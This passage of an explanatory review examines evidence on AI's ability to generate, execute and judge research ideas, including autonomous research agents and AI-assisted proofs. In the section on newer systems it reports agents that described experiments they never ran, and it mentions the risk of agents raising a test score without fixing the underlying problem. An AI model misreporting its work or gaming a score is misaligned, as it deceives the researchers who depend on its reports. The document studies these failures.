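After execution, people's ideas scored 0.66 points higher than AI's on effectiveness. Ideas vary a lot in quality, so a gap of that size among only 43 ideas could easily be due to chance. The p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, was 0.27 after a correction for testing several measures, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

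Si and colleagues also ran the test with each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, and people's ideas then scored significantly higher than AI's on every measure except novelty. This version deserves less weight because five reviews of one project are good evidence about that project but very weak evidence about AI's ideas in general, and one excellent human project would count five times. It is therefore still unclear whether people's ideas were better once carried out.

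The change in scores gives a much clearer result. AI's ideas lost 1.88 points on effectiveness and people's lost 0.05, a difference of 1.83 points (p = 0.003). This difference combines AI's initial lead of 1.17 points with its final deficit of 0.66, so it is almost three times as large as the final gap alone. Si and colleagues also say the result is clearer because comparing each idea with itself removes the differences in quality between ideas. But this helps only if ideas that start with high scores tend to finish with high scores, and they found that initial and final scores were mostly weakly related, so the size of the combined gap probably matters more.

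The study is good evidence that experts overrated AI's proposals relative to people's, but weak evidence that AI's ideas were worse. Chance in which ideas were selected for execution may also explain some of the drop in AI's scores. In the full first stage, AI's clearest lead was on novelty, but among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, AI led significantly on all four measures before execution. If the selection happened to include AI ideas that the first panel had overrated, their scores would have dropped with any new panel.

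The two sets of scores were only weakly related, which is a problem for anyone who chooses projects from proposals. Among AI's ideas, those that the first panel found more exciting tended to excite the second panel less (a moderate negative correlation). With 24 ideas, this could be due to chance, but it offers no support for funding the AI proposals that sound best.

### What a proposal hides

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and many on the first panel assumed that it would. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would be publishable "if the experiments show significant improvements". This assumption favors bold ideas that are likely to fail. Suppose reviewers would give idea A 8 points and idea B 6 points if they work, and either one 2 points if it fails. If A has a 20% chance of working and B has a 60% chance, A will average 3.2 after execution and B 4.4,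 but a reviewer who assumes success will still prefer A.

Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could look at the results. One of the AI's ideas, Empathetic Cascading Networks, performed little better than a basic prompt asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements, problems the first panel had almost entirely overlooked.

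Proposals can also promise studies that take too much time or money to carry out. One AI idea on adapting a model's answers to different cultures included a study with native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason the first panel liked it. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out didn't change the results, so such plans explain only a small part of the fall.

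Stricter reviewing can't be the whole explanation either, because it should also have lowered the scores of people's ideas, which hardly changed on three of the four measures. Perhaps researchers tend to propose ideas they have already partly tried, so they know where the method is likely to fail. A model learns mostly from published papers, which rarely describe failed attempts. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

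### Theories that had to predict real data

An easier way to test a scientific idea is to check whether it predicts existing data. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models, 13 professors and 60 doctoral students what distinguishes academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from those that don't. Each model and person received the same list of 13 features, such as the estimated share of female authors. For each kind of inequality, they picked five features and three pairs of features as the most important, predicted the direction of each effect, and wrote a theory to explain it.

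The researchers found the actual patterns by running machine-learning programs on roughly 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. To score a contributor's single features, they took the number of correct features with the right direction, subtracted the number with the wrong direction, and divided by five. A perfect answer scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. For pairs, they divided by three instead. They also averaged the predictions within each group and scored the result.

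| Prediction | Average person | Average AI | All people combined | All AIs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The average AI significantly outperformed the average person on two of the four tasks and matched people on the other two. Its lead was wide on pairs for race. When each group's results were combined, people did significantly better on single features for race, and no other difference was significant.

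People gained more than the AIs did from combining their predictions because they made different mistakes. Suppose two contributors each name two right features and three wrong ones, for a score of 0.4. If they named the same five features, their combined score is still 0.4. If they named ten different ones, it rises to about 0.57, because they have found four of the five right features. In the experiment, people's predictions were on average 86% more diverse than the AIs', and people's combined predictions of single features were still better than the AIs' when the groups were the same size.

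The AIs' theories were also more elaborate, typically with about seven causal links and five hidden variables, compared with five and two in people's theories. Their written explanations were more than twice as long. Two senior academics and a language model rated the theories blind and scored the AIs' much higher. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal links, but those theories didn't predict the data any better. As with Si and colleagues' proposals, the qualities that impressed raters were a poor guide to whether an idea would work.

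After making their predictions, contributors saw the real patterns and could revise their theories. The AIs rewrote more than people did, but they changed about as much when nearly right as when badly wrong, while people made larger changes after larger errors. Fitting the revision to the size of the error may matter more for research than an accurate first guess, because most first guesses fail.

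Li and colleagues warn against generalizing from four predictions on a single subject. A fixed list of 13 features may suit AI better than the usual work of deciding what to measure. The human contributors received authorship of the paper but were not paid for accuracy, and they spent an average of 2.7 hours on the whole survey. Expertise may help when a task is hard. The 17 people who had published on inequality averaged 0.12 on the gender pairs, where everyone else was close to guessing.

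### The kinds of ideas AI proposes

Even if each AI idea is reasonable, a field that relied on them could end up with too many of the same kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compared nine models' proposals with the ideas in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier works it probably built on, gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea.

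The models mostly proposed connecting existing work. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas started from the claim that existing lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of published ideas. Between 23% and 39% used synthesis as the main method, compared with 5% of published ideas. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the central operation in 34% of their ideas and 2% of people's. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing one part of an existing method. Letting the models reason at length increased the imbalance; for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of ideas about disconnected work rose from 52% to 59%.

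The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers provided, though other wordings gave similar results. A bigger problem is that the human ideas came from finished papers. A researcher may plan to combine two methods, find that it doesn't work, and publish a paper about replacing a faulty component instead. Part of the difference between the AI and human ideas could therefore come from comparing proposals with completed projects.

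### An agent with six days and a research question

AI agents can now run their own experiments, so researchers can test whether the agents get from a question to a worthwhile finding. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) reports four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more resources and a harder standard to meet. The study took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. Neither paper had been published, so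 the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

Both graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had no trouble with the technical work. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and both graders said these resembled the human teams' initial ideas. The personas paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4.

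The agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and, after their first setbacks, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. The grader called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

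The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors prefer to call it poor judgment or getting locked into a belief.

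The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low, particularly as the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either. The test did not include a human team with the same six days. It shows that the agents' papers fell short of a top conference's standard, as many human papers do.

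To check that the result didn't depend on one model, the researchers repeated the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent used real data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small to be conclusive and found nothing new. It spent all of its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

### What 936 agents produced in twelve weeks

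Two projects are a very small sample. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research website alphaXiv led a much larger study, released in November 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 human-run laboratories set up 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models, and chose their topics and budgets. Over twelve weeks the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

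Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with 202 human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigor and for not overstating claims. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

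This comparison is weaker because the Gemini judges read only text. The same project tested 21 AI judges that read only the text of a paper, and all of them failed a simple check with scrambled words. Agents that ran the code were much better at finding faults. One agent checked its own submission, discovered that the test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. No reader could have found the leak in a proposal, and few would have found it in the finished paper. Without the leak, the method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

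A comparison within one subject suggests a much larger gap in novelty. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of their 125 main studies on it, 20% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers from leading conferences. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built.

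These percentages exaggerate the difference. Conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty and good results, while the agents earned as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. Human researchers also abandon many projects before they reach a conference. The preprints are a fairer comparison in this respect, and their lead in novelty over the agents' work was small. The agents' work does seem less novel than people's, but how much less is unclear.

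### Which of these results may be out of date?

AI's ability to carry out experiments has improved. Si and colleagues hired people partly because the coding agents of the time were unreliable on complex, open-ended projects. A year later, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test completed all the engineering. Nearly all of the researchers' collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

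It is unclear whether current models' ideas would hold up better when carried out. Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) argues that a limit measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, and that since 2019 newer models have passed such limits within months. This is a good reason not to dismiss a 2026 model's proposals because of Si and colleagues' result, but it is not a reason to trust them. Repeating the study would cost much less now because agents could do a lot of the work.

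The evidence that AI proposes a narrow range of ideas is more current and includes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. More reasoning made the imbalance worse, so reasoning models seem unlikely to fix it on their own.

Poor judgment in open-ended research also seems to persist in newer systems than Opus 4.8. According to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written news summary, nine agents tried to answer open questions from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra did best, but none of the agents' 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements. An integrity check found problems in 114 of the papers, and several agents described experiments they had never run. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers. Hong (2026) tested more general work in *How good are Fable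 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving those two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard the group sets for its employees.

AI may be further along in theoretical research. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field or topic and access to the literature, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they expected a full review to take months and don't claim that all of the work is correct or new. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made no progress on the data-detection question. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of work. A proof assistant can confirm each step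 of a theorem, while the agent working on data detection had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

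## Can AI solve problems that people had failed to solve?

AI has solved several problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, including one from 1859. Nearly all of these successes come from fields where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. People usually chose the problem, and they contributed more to some of the results than the headlines suggested.

### Generate, test and repeat

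The simplest version of the method has four steps.

1. A person describes the problem and writes a program that scores any proposed answer.
2. The AI proposes many answers.
3. The program tests them all and discards those that fail.
4. The AI sees the best of the rest and writes variations on them, which go back to step 3.

If only one in 1,000 of an AI's proposals is right, anyone who tries a single proposal will almost certainly fail, but a system that tests 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding a right one, and with 5,000 the chance is above 99%. The wrong proposals do no harm as long as testing them takes little work. But if each test took 103 hours, the average time researchers spent carrying out an idea in a study by Si and colleagues, testing 1,000 would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

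Step 4 helps most when an answer has many parts. If an answer has ten parts and the AI has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right at once is 1 in 100 billion billion. But if the checker shows which parts are right and the system keeps them, the AI needs about 100 attempts per part, or 1,000 in total.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early success for this method with a language model. One of its problems was to lay out as many cards as possible without any three forming a valid set, in a version of the card game Set where each card has eight features instead of four. The model wrote short programs that built such layouts, and a computer checked each layout and counted its cards. After about a million programs, FunSearch found a layout of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applied the same method to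 longer programs. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

For a proof, the checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Checking can be very fast. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939, and that others had verified the result by the next morning.

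The systems behind the largest results of 2026 follow the four steps only loosely. Their agents also read papers, make plans and criticize one another's arguments, so they reject many bad ideas before a formal check.

### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, describe how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Over many decades, mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

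Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. The subagents tested their ideas numerically against known zeros, reviewed one another's work and proved the final result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to make sure the result was new.

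Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude made the mathematical choices, but it built on published work, combining a recent line of research on the zeros with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Two Anthropic mathematicians then checked the argument, and Claude wrote a Lean version with another employee.

The advance did not bring a proof of the full hypothesis much closer. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these methods to a proof. Even a figure of 100% would not prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros and some could still lie elsewhere without lowering the percentage.

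### Navier–Stokes and its disputed origin

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

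OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff directed the work. They began on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones, and gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used a coding agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others, much like step 4 of the basic method. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

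The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a blowup by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the force in their construction was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. AI supplied the missing step, a construction in which the force stays smooth.

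Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been close to the same result. They had spent about a year privately extending this strategy together, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-August they proved blowup with a smooth force for fluids without friction. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing a rumor that it later realized was about the pair. Quanta Magazine reads Buckmaster's statement as suggesting that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the two mathematicians' work with OpenAI's tools.

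OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. At first it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI has since said its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, but outsiders can't check this. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumor gave it useful information, because a team that believes others have just solved such a problem has good reason to spend heavily on it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

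Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result on November 20, showing that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. It received little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge found the proof with Claude and explained how they divided the work in the letter announcing it, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and then found a similar setting in the real problem. Alpöge writes that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", supplying dozens of surprising steps. One linked together an enormous number of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected the length of this chain alone to astonish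 other mathematicians.

This is therefore a success for a leading expert working with AI. It doesn't show what Claude would have done if Sumner had asked again for "a real stab". By the letter's timeline, the final advance took about six weeks, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but its length barely mattered for checking whether it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Lean's mathematical library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in the library. Finally, several separately written proof checkers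 accepted every step, one of them in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Only the first check needs human judgment. It is also the easiest to overlook, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Experts have examined the statements of famous problems for years, but for a new problem, someone has to write a correct statement.

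### Breaking a code and retraining a model

Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens it. Such an attack is simple to test, since anyone can run it on a small version of the scheme and see whether it works.

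Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher who worked with it gave occasional project-management guidance and was not a specialist in this type of cryptography. The attack was still too slow to break HAWK's larger versions in practice. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and making it safe again would have required larger keys. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

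In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents to invent training methods that would reduce ten failures in language models, including deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. The agents could check their methods with public tests for these failures. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same tests. The best AI methods did better than the researchers' methods.

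The comparison was uneven because the people designed their methods in one shot, while the agents' best methods came from a process that could use test scores to guide the next attempt. The result is good evidence that an AI with test feedback beats an expert without it, but much weaker evidence that each of the AI's ideas was better. The agents also did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, which suggests that the quality of the first idea mattered little once the agents could use test scores to revise it.

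A system that works towards a score may learn to raise it without fixing the problem. The researchers checked for this by trying the methods on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements held up in all three cases.

### When each test takes hours

In materials research and much of physics, researchers check proposed solutions by experiment, which a computer can't speed up much. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, let a group of AI agents run a laboratory studying tiny defects in diamond that respond to microwave pulses. The defects differ slightly from one another, so researchers must take calibration measurements before they can predict how a sample will respond.

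The agents had to choose their own question. Over about 30 hours, an agent acting as lead scientist rejected 75 proposals as already known, logically flawed, unimportant or impossible to test. Most of the early ones were variations on the same few ideas, showing the lack of diversity that earlier sections describe. Another agent then banned those ideas, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions.

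They chose to ask how many calibration measurements are enough to predict the response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. The accepted proposal had shown that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 are enough, which is 91 for three pulses. The lead agent proved that the minimum is *L*² + 1, or 10 for three pulses.

The first experiment agreed with the theory on all ten measures of accuracy. But two control measurements failed, so the agents called the result inconclusive. They found that the signal had drifted during the morning and jumped by 2.9% when somebody switched on the lights. They redesigned the measurement, kept the same standards and ran it again for six hours. This time the controls passed, and the key quantity was 40.0. The theory had predicted 39.7, and two simpler methods had predicted zero.

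At six hours a test, trying 650 ideas would take more than five months without a break, so the agents had to rule out most ideas without testing them and run only a few experiments. They chose well, but they had set the question themselves, so the study doesn't show that AI can solve a laboratory problem that people had failed to solve. People had also built the apparatus and set its safety limits. A drug trial takes years, so testing a poor idea would waste far more time.

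### Is this creativity or search?

A skeptic can describe all of this as very large-scale search. Claude went through 650 ideas on the zeta function before it found a good one, and OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on Navier–Stokes. Much of the material also came from earlier work. The zeta result combined published techniques, the Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach that two people had introduced, and the HAWK attack extended well-known tools. On this view, AI succeeds because it can make thousands of wrong attempts and a checker can identify the rare one that works.

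But blind search could not have found any of these proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to test. A system that succeeds after hundreds or thousands of attempts must be proposing moves far better than random ones. Human mathematicians also discard most of what they try, and nobody thinks less of a proof because of the failed attempts before it.

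Some of the ideas have surprised experts. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a 23-year-old with no advanced training asked ChatGPT to prove a conjecture, and it did so using a method no human had thought of. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to commentators but turned out to be brilliant. The comparison suits both sides because AlphaGo combined a huge search with a learned estimate of which moves were promising.

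These results are new and useful, so they are creative by the usual definition, though not to people who believe that creativity requires intention. Evidence is more help in judging how new the mathematics is. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, who said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams adds that the proof was too long and rough at its release for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

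Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a result is true, and AI's proofs have been worse at this than at being correct. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof from the work with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". Alpöge expects the Riemann argument to become much simpler, and a 76,000-line version appeared within a week. How the AI found such proofs will matter less if people can turn them into ideas they understand and reuse.

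### Who chose the problems?

People chose all the famous problems. Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found the result about the share of zeros along the way. OpenAI's staff picked the Millennium problems and decided when to concentrate on one. A model left to itself may choose an easier problem. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from Anthropic's work on cryptography in which a researcher complains that models think a problem is impossible "so they don't try", and later insists, "we don't want to change the targets".

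A person who picks a famous problem has already done some of the creative work. Generations of mathematicians have established, for example, that the Riemann hypothesis is precise, important and probably true. Companies have their own reasons to prefer famous problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a declaration by more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, who argue that using such problems as a benchmark for AI harms the field.

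The published successes also don't show how often AI fails. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which would imply a much higher success rate if the company had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had named it as the test in advance, so nobody can say that AI happened to pick an easy target.

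### What happens without a checker?

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. They took three recent conference papers about how AI models work internally and split the findings into 10 to 12 separate discoveries. They then gave the agents each paper's main question without its findings, and counted how many of the discoveries the agents made.

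Six agents, running on models from three companies, worked in an environment called Station, where they chose their own approaches and read one another's reports. Du and Chung thought the agents might value different results than human researchers would, or might drift towards easy questions. A supervising agent therefore made them stick to a chosen direction for a minimum time, and the system regularly prompted them to consider whether a human expert would find their work important. The table shows the share of the findings that Station and two other systems recovered.

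| Question | Station | AI Scientist-v2 | Codex Multiagent-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% to 19.2% | 6.1% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 32.4% to 37.0% | 33.3% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 0.0% to 11.1% | 6.7% |

Station did far better than the other two systems, although all three had the same time for experiments. Without the supervisor and the regular self-assessment, its score on the first question fell to 57.9%, so most of its lead there must come from something else, perhaps from independent agents building on each other's reports. The models may have seen some of these papers in training, but the other systems ran on the same or similar models and recovered little.

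These results are better than those of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, which gave up on their best ideas within hours. But people had again chosen the questions, knowing that each had led to a good paper. The scoring also counted only the findings that matched, so including dull ones did not lower a report's score. Du and Chung say the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting. The agents usually missed the deeper explanations, such as that the game-playing AI plans both forwards from its position and backwards from its goal.

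Success with a checker shows that an AI produces some good answers, but not that the AI or anyone else could pick them out without the checker. Suppose again that one proposal in 1,000 is right, but replace the checker with a reviewer who always accepts a right answer and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The reviewer will approve about 51 proposals, only one of them right. This reviewer would be very useful for judging ten human proposals, but of little use for finding the one that works among 1,000 from an AI.

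*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research depends on judgments no one can easily check, AI's work can look convincing and still contain mistakes that both people and other agents miss. The paper is about AI safety, the field in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents beat the experts, but those agents worked on failures that public tests can already measure. When nobody knows how to measure a failure, agents have no score to improve, and researchers have to judge for themselves whether a proposed fix is any good.

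## Can AI tell which ideas are good?

Recent AI models can often predict which machine-learning experiments will work, and one specially trained model did better at this than human experts. When a question has no measurable answer, such as which safety research is most worth doing, even the best models have scored only a little better than chance.

### How much a poor judge costs

The best-of-N formula assumes that a firm can recognize its best idea. In practice, a firm picks the idea that gets the highest score from a panel, a survey or an AI, and those scores contain errors. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

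expected quality of the top-scored idea = average + *r* × standard deviation × e(N)

An idea that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only *r* standard deviations above average in true quality. The rest of its high score is error. The firm therefore gets only a fraction *r* of the gain that a perfect judge would deliver, as Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*

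In the earlier example, people's ideas averaged 40 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the best of 100 was worth about 65. A judge with an *r* of 0.5 would, on average, pick an idea worth about 52.5.

The table shows how far above average the chosen idea should be, in standard deviations. The second column shows how often the judge would pick the better of two random ideas, which is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. This lets readers compare studies that report correlations with those that report percentages.

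| Judge's *r* | Picks the better of two | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With an *r* of 0.5, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the chosen idea by 0.37 standard deviations. Keeping 100 ideas and raising *r* to 0.8 improves it by 0.75, about twice as much. A judge with an *r* of 0.5 would need about 20,000 ideas to do equally well.

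Poor judgment can also change which source of ideas is best, because it reduces the benefit of a wide spread in quality but not of a high average. In the circular-economy contest, with perfect selection, the best of 100 crowd ideas had an estimated value of 4.20, compared with 4.10 for the best of 100 from GPT-4. With an *r* of 0.5, GPT-4 is very slightly ahead, at 3.81 to 3.78. A firm that is bad at recognizing good ideas therefore has less reason to pay for a crowd's variety.

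The formula can give too high an estimate if the highest scores come from something other than quality, such as persuasive writing. It also can't help when *r* is close to zero, and Si and colleagues found only a weak link between experts' ratings of research proposals and of the finished projects.

### Do models judge creativity as people do?

Researchers often test an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, mostly small, cheap ones from 2025 such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

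Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, and Lyu and colleagues asked the models how important each one was. On average, the models treated 17 as important. Those 17 covered every standard related to novelty but left out four of the five about an idea's social and market context, including brand, fashion and mass-market appeal. The number ranged from 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 20 for GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast.

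The researchers then had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Three trained people and all six models rated every idea. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the human raters' average. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, and the two models with the broadest standards agreed most with the human raters.

Averaging the six models did not beat GPT-4.1 mini alone, which had a correlation of 0.52, so the models probably share many of their mistakes. But another group of people may not do much better than a correlation of 0.50. In Terwiesch and colleagues' product test, two panels rated the same ideas in different wording, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.53.

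In a third experiment, 1,195 people each rated the creativity of one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some read only a description, while others also read one sentence about the product's context, such as its brand or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by an average of 0.18 points and the models' ratings by 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant for the models. People's ratings rose most with information about fashionability (0.33 points) and brand (0.29).

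The models' ratings may have been the better measure of originality because they ignored this information. A gadget doesn't become more original when a famous company sells it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models could help screen scientific proposals, because they may give less weight to an applicant's status. But brand and fashion affect what sells, so a model that ignores them may mislead a firm that wants to predict sales.

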